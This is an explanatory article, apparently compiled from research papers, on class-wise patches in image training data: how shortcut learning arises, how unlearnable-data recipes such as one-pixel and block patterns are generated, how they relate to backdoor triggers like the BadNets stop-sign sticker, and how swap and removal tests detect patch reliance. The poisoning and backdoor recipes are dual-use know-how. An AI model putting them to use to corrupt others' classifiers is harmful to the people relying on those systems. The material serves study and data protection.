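# Class-wise patches in training images: when a network learns a mark tied to the label instead of the picture

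## What is a class-wise patch, and when does it count as a shortcut?

A class-wise patch is an artificial pattern that someone adds to or pastes over every training image of one class, with a different pattern for each class. Suppose every cat photograph in a training set has a small red square in one corner and every dog photograph has a blue one. A neural network can then sort the whole training set by the colour of the square, but a network that does so cannot tell a cat from a dog once the squares are gone. Some researchers make such patches to find out what networks learn from images. Others add them to published photographs so that anyone who collects them without permission and trains a classifier on them gets one that does not work.

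### Training and testing an image classifier

An image classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It turns an image into a list of probabilities, one per class, and the class with the highest probability is its prediction. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, describe training as a search for the parameters Θ that make a sum of errors as small as possible:

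Θ* = argmin Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its correct label, F_Θ is the network, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. The search uses heuristics because finding an exact solution is impractical. Afterwards, the developer counts how many images from a separate test set the network classifies correctly. The formula contains nothing about cats, dogs or squares, so the network can learn any rule that lowers L on the training images.

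Much of the research on class-wise patches uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird, frog and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18, a widely used network of moderate size, on the unaltered images and got about 95% accuracy.

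### Two ways to mark an image

Write x for an image and y for its class. One way to mark the image is to add a pattern:

x' = x + d_y

The pattern d_y has the same size as the image and is identical for every image of class y. The other way is to paste a pattern over part of the image:

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · p_y

The mask m equals 1 where the patch p_y sits and 0 everywhere else, and the multiplication is done pixel by pixel, so the patch replaces the part of the picture it covers and leaves the rest unchanged. Mask values between 0 and 1 give a translucent watermark. The class can also be encoded in the mask instead of the patch. In *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) chose a different random set of pixels for each class and set them all to maximum brightness. One version set an average of only 22 of the 3,072 values in each image.

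Keeping the mark invisible requires a limit on its size, called the perturbation budget. The usual form is ‖d‖ ≤ ε, where ‖d‖ is the largest change to any single value and ε is often 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each may change by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range, which Huang and colleagues treat as imperceptible. The limit suits added patterns but hardly fits pasted ones, since pasting one white pixel on a black background changes that pixel by the full 255 steps while leaving the rest of the image intact. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists a method that alters a single pixel per image as unbounded. Comparing added and pasted patches of "equal strength" therefore requires choosing how to measure strength, and that choice can decide the result.

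Class-wise patterns also differ from sample-wise perturbations, which change from image to image even within a class. Marking the whole CIFAR-10 training set takes ten class-wise patterns or 50,000 sample-wise ones. Huang and colleagues argue that the important difference is that a class-wise pattern correlates explicitly with the label, so a network can lower its training error directly by learning the pattern. They demonstrated this with plain random noise within the 8/255 budget. The network learned to classify as usual when each image had its own noise, but when all images in a class shared the same noise, accuracy on clean test images collapsed after about the fifteenth of 60 passes through the training images.

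They saw no explicit correlation of this kind in sample-wise perturbations. But *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) reports that simple linear models, which compute a weighted sum of pixel values for each class, can easily fit the perturbations used in existing methods. Perturbations can therefore differ from image to image and still reveal the class. The border between class-wise and sample-wise marking is also gradual, because the number of patterns per class can grow from two to ten to a thousand.

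### When the learned rule is a shortcut

The standard definition of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which classifies decision rules, or ways to assign a class to an image, by the data on which they work. An overfitting solution gives the right answers on the training images but fails on new images from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution works on all three.

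Their example is a network that has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all predict the answer, and a test set drawn in the same way cannot show which of them the network uses. A small network with three fully connected layers learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Since all three features fit the training data, the network's design determined which one it learned. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken the location shortcut.

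The cats and dogs with coloured squares have the same structure. Rule A uses only the square (red means cat, blue means dog), and rule B uses only the animal. Suppose that both give a probability of 0.99 to the correct class on every training image. Under cross-entropy, the most common loss, each image then contributes −ln 0.99, about 0.01, whichever rule the network follows, because the loss depends only on the outputs. Holding back a tenth of the marked photographs as a test set does not separate the rules, since those photographs have squares too. Photographs without squares do, because B is still right on them, while A has no square to use and gets only about half right. Dogs with red squares separate the rules further, because A gets all of them wrong.

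Real networks can rely on a patch to varying degrees and need not follow either rule exclusively. A network can combine evidence from the square and the animal, in which case a faint square might change the prediction only in doubtful cases.

Geirhos and colleagues would call the patch by itself a shortcut opportunity, a feature of the data that makes an unintended solution possible. It leads to a shortcut only when the network's rule depends on it and that rule fails on the images people want classified. If every future cat photograph came with a red square, rule A would be strange but reliable. Geirhos and colleagues describe the choice of intended solution as "in the eye of the beholder".

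The definition also separates patch reliance from overfitting. Both can produce low accuracy on clean test images, but a network that relies on the patch still does well on new images with the right patch, while one that has memorised individual training images does badly on any new image. Someone who downloads a fully marked dataset and tests on a slice of it will therefore see excellent accuracy from a network that relies on the patch.

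### Backdoors, unlearnable data and accidental marks

Three easily confused lines of research involve marked training images. The oldest deliberate use is the backdoor, in which an attacker marks some training images so that the trained network behaves normally until a secret pattern, the trigger, appears in an input. Gu and colleagues built a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a sticker on them. In their traffic-sign experiments, a backdoor lowered accuracy on unmarked images by less than one percentage point. The attacker has to preserve normal accuracy because a customer who tests the network and finds it poor will reject it.

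In the simplest backdoor attack, the attacker also changes the labels of the marked images to the target class. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) contrasts this with the clean-label version, in which the attacker marks only images that already belong to the target class. This version resembles a class-wise patch because the labels are correct and the mark appears in only one class. But a backdoor attacker leaves enough images unmarked for the network to also learn the ordinary task.

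Unlearnable data has the opposite aim. The owner marks all or most of the images, keeps the labels correct, and wants a model trained on them to have low accuracy on clean images. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in its terminology for attacks on machine learning. Availability poisoning degrades a model on all samples, while targeted and backdoor poisoning cause errors on a small set. The agency adds that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal availability poisoning. With class-wise patches, they do so only when measured on clean images.

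The effect of a class-wise mark depends heavily on how many training images carry it. Huang and colleagues marked CIFAR-10 with class-wise error-minimising noise, which is optimised to make the training loss small so that the network learns little from the picture itself. Accuracy on clean test images was 16% when every training image was marked and 87% when 80% were marked. Training on only the unmarked 20% gave 84%, so nearly all the useful learning came from the images without noise.

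A class-wise patch can still act as a trigger. Huang and colleagues added the noise of a randomly chosen wrong class to clean test images and counted how often the network switched to that class. Random and error-minimising noise succeeded about three times in four only when at least 80% of the training images were marked. Noise optimised to raise the loss achieved the same with 20% marked. They concluded that their method differs from a backdoor attack, which is fair in terms of efficiency. But a network that relies on ten patches in effect has ten triggers, one per class, and does well on any image that carries the right one. Li and colleagues' claim that unlearnable data involves no hidden triggers and lowers performance on all inputs, marked or clean, is therefore too strong for class-wise patches. Unlike a backdoor attacker, the data owner doesn't plan to use the triggers. Evtimov and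 colleagues point out that backdoor attackers can influence inputs after training as well as before it.

Some marks get into training images by accident. The best-known case in Geirhos and colleagues is a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scans, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. The token predicted the disease only loosely, since every hospital has patients with and without pneumonia. A class-wise patch is the extreme version of such a mark, because it appears on every image of its class and on no others. Results with these patches therefore show what can happen when conditions most favour a shortcut, and they may not hold for accidental marks.

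### How recent surveys define unlearnable data

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 works on how to keep models from retaining data, give a definition in terms of outcomes:

Pr[M(f_θ; D_t) ≤ τ] ≥ 1 − α, where θ = Γ(D_u)

Under this definition, a learning method Γ trains a network f_θ on the altered dataset D_u. The network's usefulness M on clean test data D_t, for example its accuracy, stays below a small value τ with probability at least 1 − α. The owner wants this to hold for every learning method but can check only a finite number. The definition doesn't specify why the network fails, and a shortcut is one possible reason.

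The survey groups the methods by how they construct the perturbation. Error-based methods use a stand-in network and adjust the perturbation to raise or lower its loss. Representation-based methods shift a network's internal representation of the image away from the original or towards that of another image. Distribution-based methods derive the pattern from statistics of the data, without a stand-in network or gradients. Zhang and colleagues use the word "shortcut" only for this last group, and seven of the eight shortcut methods in their overview are class-wise.

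This usage conflicts with Geirhos's, in which a shortcut is a rule that a network has learned. The survey lists class-wise error-minimising noise as "error-based", but a network that learns to classify by that noise has learned a shortcut in Geirhos's older sense. The older sense is more useful for asking what a network has learned, because it depends on the network's behaviour and not on how the patch was made.

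### Why researchers make them

Artificial patches are useful for studying learning because the experimenter knows exactly where the patch is and can remove it, whereas nobody knows all the cues in a collection of real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues list several small datasets of this kind, including a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with pixels that predict the class. Researchers train networks on the marked images and measure how far accuracy drops on clean ones, which lets them compare how susceptible different network designs and loss functions are to relying on the patch. The patch doesn't need to be hidden for this purpose.

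When people protect their images, the main constraint is that a holiday photograph or a portfolio has to remain presentable. Owners also control only their own pictures, which seldom make up a whole class. Face recognition is an exception because each person is a class. Huang and colleagues replaced the training photographs of 50 people, in a set of 10,575, with versions containing error-minimising noise. The resulting network recognised clean photographs of those people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

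Interest in such tools has grown with the lawsuits over scraped images, which come only after the harm has occurred, but use of the tools has lagged behind. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed protective alterations of images, including eight methods that plant explicit shortcut signals. They found no evidence of deployment for five of these methods and only a proposed application for the other three.

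## How are the patches made, and how far do they lower accuracy?

A class-wise patch can be generated at random, found by searching the pixels of the images, or optimised using a neural network. The main methods date from 2021 to 2023. Most of the results below come from standard training, in which a network starts from random parameters and trains on images that all carry patches, usually with random crops and mirror flips. Results are given as clean test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, guessing scores 10% and a ResNet-18 trained on unmarked images scores about 95%.

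### Bright pixels, digits and squares

Evtimov and colleagues tried three designs in 2021. To choose the bright pixels for a class, they drew a random number for each of the 3,072 values in an image, from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 0.2. Wherever the number exceeded 0.5, they set that value to the maximum in every image of the class. With μ = 0.01, a draw must be more than 2.45 standard deviations above the mean, which happens about 0.7% of the time and changes an average of 22 values per image. Each of a pixel's three colour values has its own draw, so the marks tend to look like coloured specks.

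Evtimov and colleagues' second design is a visible watermark. They number the classes and blend each image's class number into it, using handwritten digits from MNIST. Airplanes are class 0 in CIFAR-10, so every airplane gets a zero. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so its images need up to three digits. The digit is a translucent white patch whose mask equals a chosen value α on the strokes and 0 elsewhere. With α = 0.5, each pixel under a stroke moves halfway to white. Every image gets a new handwritten digit, so two airplanes carry differently shaped zeros. The class determines which digit appears but not which pixels change, so the watermark is not class-wise in the strict sense.

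The third design changes brightness. Each class gets 32 squares placed at random on the 32 by 32 image area, and each square is equally likely to darken or brighten the pixels under it. Darkening multiplies the pixel values by γ and brightening multiplies them by 2 − γ, so γ = 0.9 gives factors of 0.9 and 1.1. The squares can overlap, and with those factors a pixel under two darkening squares keeps 81% of its brightness. All images in a class share the same pattern of factors, but its visible effect depends on the picture, since a black pixel stays black whatever the factor.

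All three designs cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from above 70% to 40% or less. On ImageNet, the bright pixels and the watermarks kept accuracy below 30%, while the same network got more than 50% when trained on unmarked images. The ImageNet network trained on images with bright pixels still reached up to 90% on its training images.

The 70% baseline is low for a ResNet-18. Evtimov and colleagues attribute this to limited computing power or insufficient tuning, and they used identical training procedures throughout to keep the comparison fair. But a fall from 70% to 40% is hard to compare with the falls from 94% in later work. The team also reports its best CIFAR-10 accuracy across several training settings and random seeds, which makes the patches look weaker than an average would.

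### Coloured blocks and random noise

Evtimov's marks are visible if one looks for them. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) introduced a simpler design, made only of coloured blocks, that stays within the usual limit of 8/255. They did so because convolutional networks seem to favour features that are local and vary slowly across the image.

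Regions-4, the version with four blocks, divides the 32 by 32 image into four squares of 16 by 16 pixels. In each square, a separate coin toss for red, green and blue decides whether to add or subtract 8/255 from that colour throughout the square. Twelve tosses therefore determine the whole pattern, which is the same for every image in the class. Each of the ten classes gets its own set of tosses. Class-wise random noise is made the same way but with a separate draw for every pixel, so it looks like fine grain instead of blocks.

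Sandoval-Segura and colleagues varied the number of blocks and trained a ResNet-18 on each version of CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. They recorded the final clean test accuracy and the peak, the highest value during training.

| Blocks per pattern | Peak accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.8 | 74.8 |
| 2 | 35.0 | 31.1 |
| 4 | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| 16 | 24.5 | 20.3 |
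| 64 | 33.2 | 13.0 |
| 128 | 44.3 | 12.2 |
| 1,024 (one per pixel) | 66.6 | 11.6 |

One block works poorly partly because three coin tosses give only eight possible colours. With ten classes, at least two must share a colour, so the patch doesn't distinguish them. Two blocks allow 64 patterns, which still leaves a roughly even chance that some pair of classes matches. Four blocks allow 4,096, and the chance falls to about 1%. Shared colours can't fully explain the result, though, because a network could still use the colours where they helped, and would then have less reason to learn the classes with a colour of their own from the picture. A faint tint over the whole image may also be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences in lighting.

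With four or more blocks, final accuracy stays between 11% and 20%, but peak accuracy during training varies much more. With per-pixel noise, the network reaches 66.6% before falling to 11.6%, so a developer who stops training at the peak gets a usable classifier. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore argue for judging patches by peak accuracy. That is the right measure if the developer has clean images to test on, because testing on held-back marked images gives no reason to stop early.

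They also made smooth, wave-like patterns by choosing a few low-frequency components at random. These lowered accuracy less than the blocks did, with final accuracies from 29% to 49%.

### Synthetic perturbations from the corners of a cube

The third recipe is from Yu and colleagues' *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*. Simple linear models could fit the perturbations made by existing methods, so they wanted to know whether artificial patterns with this property would be enough to spoil training. Their algorithm generates the patterns without using the photographs. It needs only the number of classes, the number of images in each class, the image size, a block size and a limit on the patterns' strength.

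For CIFAR-10, the algorithm uses blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It divides the image's side length of 32 pixels by 8 and adds one, which gives a 5 by 5 grid of 25 values.

1. Treat the 25 values as the coordinates of a point in a 25-dimensional space and imagine a hypercube, the equivalent of a cube in that space. Give each class its own randomly chosen corner. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, corners, so even a dataset with thousands of classes would not run out.
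2. For each image, draw 25 numbers from a standard normal distribution. Multiply them by a random 25 by 25 matrix that belongs to the class, which makes the numbers vary together in a way specific to that class. Add the coordinates of the corner.
3. Arrange the 25 values as a 5 by 5 grid and repeat each one over an 8 by 8 block. The result measures 40 by 40 pixels.
4. Crop it to 32 by 32.
5. Scale the pattern to a fixed length and add it to the image.

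In symbols, the grid for image i of class y is

g_i = c_y + A_yᵀ z_i

where c_y is the corner, A_y is the class's matrix and z_i contains the random numbers. If u_i is the pattern after the repeating and cropping, the perturbation is

d_i = r · u_i / ‖u_i‖₂, with r = √3072 × 6/255 ≈ 1.30

The length ‖u‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A length of 1.30 spread over 3,072 values means a typical change of 6/255 per value. Some values may change by more than 8/255, the usual per-value limit, because Yu's perturbations are limited only in total length. A Regions-4 pattern changes every value by exactly 8/255, which gives it a length of about 1.74. Yu's perturbations are therefore smaller by this measure.

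The patches need the repetition in step 3 to lower accuracy. When Yu and colleagues drew a separate value for each pixel instead of each block, networks trained with ordinary crops and flips still got high accuracy on clean images.

Two cat pictures share a corner and a matrix but have different random numbers, so their perturbations look related but are not identical. The recipe is therefore not strictly class-wise, whereas Regions-4 is. Zhang and colleagues list the recipe as class-wise in their 2026 survey, but *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) treats it as sample-wise. Sample-wise fits the algorithm better, although the practical difference from a class-wise patch may be small because all the points of a class lie around one corner.

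On CIFAR-10, the synthetic perturbations cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.7% to 13.5%. In the same comparison, sample-wise error-minimising noise lowered accuracy to 19.9%, and the strongest method, which adds noise optimised to raise a trained network's loss, lowered it to 6.3%. Yu and colleagues found similar falls on SVHN (photographs of house-number digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and the first 100 classes of ImageNet.

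| Dataset | Classes | ResNet-18, unmarked (%) | ResNet-18, marked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 96.2 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.7 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 74.8 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet subset | 100 | 79.7 | 11.0 |

Guessing gives 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so a network that reaches 9% or 11% has still learned something about the pictures. Because guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10, similar accuracies on the two datasets don't mean that the patch worked equally well on both.

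The biggest practical difference is speed. Yu and colleagues' algorithm takes less than three seconds for each of the three datasets they timed and needs no graphics processor. On a server with a graphics processor, error-minimising noise took about 45 minutes for SVHN, almost an hour for CIFAR-10 and nearly eight hours for the ImageNet subset. The noise that raises the loss took somewhat longer. The algorithm also works without a sample of similar images, whereas Huang and colleagues needed photographs of 100 other people to make the noise for their face-recognition experiment. Yu and colleagues marked the photographs of 50 people in the same dataset, and the network recognised clean photographs of them 13.6% of the time.

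### A single pixel

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, shrink the patch to a single pixel. They choose one position and one colour for each class and paste that pixel into every image of the class. They examine the images to find where the pixel will stand out, instead of choosing at random.

To keep the search small, they allow only colours whose red, green and blue values are each 0 or 1. That leaves eight: black, white, the three primaries and their three mixtures. An image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, so there are 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 candidates per class. Each gets a score:

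G = mean change / variance of the change

The change is the sum of the differences in red, green and blue between the original pixel and the new colour. Its mean and variance are calculated across all images of the class. A good candidate therefore changes the pixel a lot and by about the same amount in every image.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the top left corner of most airplane photographs shows bright sky. Painting that corner black might change it by 2.4 on average, out of a possible 3, with a variance of 0.1, for a score of 24. In the centre, where some photographs show sky and others a dark fuselage, black might produce an average change of 1.5 with a variance of 0.5, for a score of 3, so the search would pick the corner. It runs separately for each class and needs no neural network. Wu and colleagues report that the whole procedure takes about 30 seconds, compared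 with about half an hour for error-minimising noise.

The patches lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.0% to 15.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 76.2% to 9.7% on the first 100 classes of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 15.2% with two pixels per image and 9.7% with three, which is no better than guessing, and adding a fourth pixel made no difference.

Measured by length, a change to a single pixel can be as strong a mark as a pattern over the whole image. Turning a black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, which gives a length of √3, or about 1.73. The Regions-4 pattern has a length of 1.74, spread over all 3,072 values. The one-pixel mark is usually somewhat shorter than 1.73, because few of the original pixels are completely black or white.

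### Error-minimising noise

All these patches are much simpler than the optimised noise used for the same purpose. Huang and colleagues introduced one kind, error-minimising noise, in 2021. They reasoned that a network learns by correcting its errors, so it has almost nothing left to correct if the noise already brings the loss on an image close to zero.

For the class-wise form, the task is to find one pattern d_y per class that solves

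min over d, min over Θ: Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ + d_yᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖d‖ ≤ 8/255

The parameters Θ and the patterns d both lower the loss, whereas in adversarial training the parameters lower it and the noise raises it.

Huang and colleagues solve this by alternating between the two. They start with an untrained ResNet-18, the source network, and patterns that have yet to be optimised. They train the network on marked CIFAR-10 images for ten steps. Then they freeze it and work through a fifth of the training set, adjusting the pattern of each image's class:

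d_y ← clip(d_y − a · sign(∇L), −8/255, 8/255)

The gradient ∇L shows how the loss would change if each pixel value went up slightly. The update moves every value by a small step a, a tenth of the budget, in the direction that lowers the loss, and clipping keeps the pattern within its limits. Adjustments from different images accumulate in the same pattern, so it comes to lower the loss across the whole class. The network then trains for another ten steps, and the procedure repeats until the network misclassifies fewer than 10% of the marked images. Huang and colleagues stress that the network must get only a little training between updates, presumably because a network that had learned the pictures well would already have a low loss, leaving little for the noise to reduce.

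The sample-wise form keeps a separate pattern for each image, makes 20 adjustments at a time instead of one, and continues until the error rate is below 1%. Huang and colleagues estimate that making it for CIFAR-10 takes about 60% of the time needed to train a network normally, compared with 10% for the class-wise form. Yu's timings are for noise adjusted separately for each image, so they overstate how much time a simple recipe saves over class-wise optimised noise.

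Class-wise noise takes less work to make than sample-wise noise, and it generally lowers accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 16.4% with class-wise noise and 19.9% with sample-wise noise. The gap is wider on CIFAR-100, where ResNet-18 reached 4.0% with class-wise noise and 14.8% with sample-wise noise. That 4.0% is also lower than the 9.0% Yu and colleagues got with synthetic perturbations.

The pattern doesn't have to cover the whole image, but at this strength it can't be very small. Huang and colleagues attached a square patch of class-wise noise at a random place in each image. Accuracy fell to 19.2% with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, but only to 87.2% with patches of 8 by 8. Wu's single pixel lowers accuracy far more than the 8 by 8 patch. It is always in the same place within a class, and its value can change by the full range, whereas each value in Huang's patch changes by no more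 than 3%. The comparison doesn't show which of these two differences matters more.

The noise does not have to be optimised to produce low accuracy on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues considered their optimised class-wise noise better than random noise mainly because stopping training early does not defeat it. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* confirms this for per-pixel noise, where accuracy peaked at 33.2% with the optimised patterns and 66.6% with the random ones. But Regions-4, which takes twelve coin tosses per class to generate, had a lower peak than the optimised noise, at 24.5%, and its final accuracy was 11.5%, compared with 19.2% for the optimised noise.

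### How well the figures hold up

Researchers have since repeated many of these tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The table compares early results with the 2023 measurements by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who trained on all five kinds of marked data with the same settings. The last column gives another measurement, where one exists, from either *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) or the 2026 survey.

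| Recipe | Early result (%) | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023 (%) | Further result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise random noise | 11.6 | 10.0 | 18.5 (*Autoregressive Perturbations*) |
| Regions-4 | 11.5 | 10.3 | 20.8 (*Autoregressive Perturbations*) |
| Yu's synthetic perturbations | 13.5 | 25.8 | – |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15.6 | 15.4 | 32.9 (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 16.4 | 14.5 | 13.3 (Zhang and colleagues) |

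Every recipe lowers accuracy by at least 60 percentage points in every measurement, but their ranking is much less certain. Yu's perturbations lowered accuracy more than the one-pixel shortcut in the early results but less in 2023, and several accuracy figures roughly double from one laboratory to another. The networks trained for 60 to 200 epochs, and the random recipes produce a different set of patterns each time. The same name can also refer to different recipes. For random noise, *Autoregressive Perturbations* uses a normal distribution, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues use coin tosses. A difference of five or ten points between two recipes is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

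Class-wise patches repeatedly cause large falls in accuracy on images of 32 by 32 pixels, but the results on larger photographs are less consistent. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 got 63.4% with unmarked images, 56.9% with the one-pixel shortcut and 47.3% with class-wise error-minimising noise. Wu and colleagues had reported 9.7% with the one-pixel shortcut, and Huang and colleagues 2.7% with the class-wise noise. Zhang and colleagues chose other classes, used a fifth of the training images and trained with data augmentation, which can weaken a patch. Still, a patch that lowers accuracy by seven points instead of 66 is of little use to someone who wants to protect photographs.

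### Which recipes are still in use

Several of these recipes are still standard baselines in 2026. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with twelve others, including error-minimising noise, Yu's synthetic perturbations and the one-pixel shortcut. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the first two as baselines. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) includes error-minimising noise among its eight baselines, but not Yu's perturbations or the one-pixel shortcut. Evtimov's designs have largely dropped out of these comparisons, and the 2026 survey omits them from its overview of major methods.

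The newer methods also borrow from the older ones. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) directly continues Yu's work by showing how to make perturbations using only linear classifiers. Wang and colleagues combine sample-wise noise with a class-wise tint, which shifts the red, green and blue of every image in a class by three fixed amounts. The tint resembles the one-block pattern that did so badly in 2022, but a search procedure now chooses the amounts using trained networks, and measures of visual similarity, rather than a fixed limit of 8/255, restrict the tint.

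*When Priors Backfire* also uses class-wise noise but optimises it differently from Huang's method. First, as in Huang's method, a copy of the source network trains on images that carry the noise of their own class. The next step adds the noise of a different class, say the dog noise to a cat picture, and adjusts it until the network classifies the picture as a dog. Li, Xu and colleagues designed this noise for networks that can already recognise cats, so it has to override the picture, whereas Huang's noise only has to agree with it.

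## How can one tell that a network reads the patch and not the picture?

The accuracies in the tables above all come from removal tests, in which a network trained on marked images classifies images without the patch. A network that relies on the patch should score low, but so might one that memorised its training photographs or failed to train. The marks may also have damaged the pictures so badly that there was little else to learn. Wu and colleagues ruled out damage from their single pixel by showing that a ResNet-18 trained on unmarked photographs still classified 99.5% of them correctly after the pixel was added. Damage is harder to rule out for methods that visibly blur the images.

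Better evidence comes from keeping the picture the same and changing the patch.

### Right patch, wrong patch, no patch

The two rules from the cats-and-dogs example also apply to a test set with ten equally common classes. A pure patch reader classifies by the patch alone. A pure object recogniser ignores the patch and classifies some share of the pictures correctly, say 90%.

On new images with the right patch, the patch reader gets 100%. In a swap test, where each image carries the patch of a wrong class, it gets 0%. In a removal test it has nothing to go on. Suppose that it then assigns a share q_k of the images to class k, regardless of what they show. A tenth of the images really belong to each class, so its expected accuracy is

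Σ_k (1/10) · q_k = 1/10

because the shares add up to 1. It makes no difference whether it spreads its guesses evenly or calls every image a frog. The object recogniser gets 90% on all three tests.

The swap test is the most informative of the three, because 0% accuracy is much harder to get than 10%. A network that has learned nothing labels about one image in ten correctly by chance. To get every image wrong, a network has to predict the class of the patch instead of the class of the picture.

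Swap and removal tests can also give very different scores for the same network. A network that has learned both cues, but follows the patch when they disagree, scores close to 0% on swapped images and does well on images without a patch. The street-sign classifier with a backdoor behaved this way, classifying signs accurately unless they had a sticker on them. A low removal score shows that the network can't classify from the picture alone. It may still contain usable information about the picture, which researchers test for by retraining its last layer.

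Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, ran all three tests. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and made three marked versions of the dataset:

- In the first, they converted the photographs to greyscale and turned about 5% of the pixels black or white, using the same pixels for every image of a class.
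- In the second, also in greyscale, they added a faint noise pattern to each class, with values from a range only eight brightness steps wide.
- In the third, they kept the colours and changed a single pixel, with a random position and value for each class. The other 50,175 pixels stayed as they were.

Malhotra and Bowers started with two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and the much deeper ResNet-101, that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. They chose pretrained networks to give them the best chance of using the objects' shapes, then replaced the final layers and continued training on the marked images at a low learning rate.

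The results were the same for both networks and all three marks. Accuracy was nearly perfect with the right mark, zero with swapped marks, and at chance with no mark. A network that read only the patch would get almost exactly these scores, and they held even when the mark was a single pixel out of 50,176. Training from scratch, other optimisers and common ways to limit overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, didn't change the pattern.

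### When a removal test misleads

Another experiment by Malhotra and Bowers shows a weakness of the removal test. The added noise differed from image to image, and only its average brightness depended on the class. The networks did worse on images with no noise than on images with the noise of a wrong class. A network that read only the class cue would do the opposite. Malhotra and Bowers suggest that the networks had come to depend on noise being present at all. Removing a mark can therefore lower accuracy both by taking away the cue and by making the image unfamiliar to the network, and the test doesn't separate these two effects.

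The baseline also changes if only some classes carry marks. When Malhotra and Bowers added a pixel tied to the label in only three of the ten classes, accuracy on those three fell below chance for images without the pixel, presumably because the network had learned to treat its absence as a sign of the other seven classes.

Covering the patch instead of removing it causes further problems. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, trained networks on four groups of CIFAR-100 classes, two of which carried a magenta square of 4 by 4 pixels. They measured reliance on the patch as accuracy with the magenta square minus accuracy with a black square painted over it. A network trained from scratch scored 62.8% and 60.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. This is weak evidence that the network ignored the patch. Both patched groups had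 the same magenta square, so a network that read only the patch couldn't have told them apart and would have got only 50% on them. The black square is also a mark, and the network had never seen it in training.

### Random patches, and patches without a picture

Another variant gives each test image the patch of a randomly chosen class, which may be the correct one. In *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) used it alongside matched and swapped patches to test ResNet-18 networks. They tested Regions-4, the one-pixel shortcut, autoregressive noise generated by a different rule for each class, and a method that blurs each class differently.

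| Patch on the test image | Pure patch reader (%) | Regions-4 (%) | Autoregressive noise (%) | One pixel (%) | Class-wise blur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right class | 100 | 99.99 | 100 | 86.33 | 93.17 |
| Next class in the list | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.86 | 6.38 |
| Random class | 10 | 10.42 | 10.40 | 12.41 | 14.88 |

The networks trained on Regions-4 and autoregressive noise rely on the patch about as completely as one could expect. For the blur, low accuracy after removal could mean only that the network learned from damaged pictures. The swap test rules this out, because such a network wouldn't drop from 93% to 6% when the test images carry a different blur.

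The random-patch score is hard to interpret by itself, since a network that guesses also gets 10%. We can mostly calculate it from the other two rows, because one image in ten gets the right patch by chance and nine get a wrong one. For the blur, this gives (93.17 + 9 × 6.38) / 10, or 15.1%, close to the measured 14.9%. For the single pixel, it gives 9.4%, but the measured score is 12.4%. The network must therefore classify about 4% of images correctly on average across the nine wrong pixels, not the 0.86% measured with the pixel for the next class in the list. Random patches are useful as a check on a swap test that tries only one wrong class per image.

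The reverse of a removal test keeps the patch and removes the picture. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, gave ResNet-18 networks the patterns alone. A network that relied on recognising objects could only guess, but these networks reached 100% accuracy with Regions-4, class-wise random noise and class-wise error-minimising noise.

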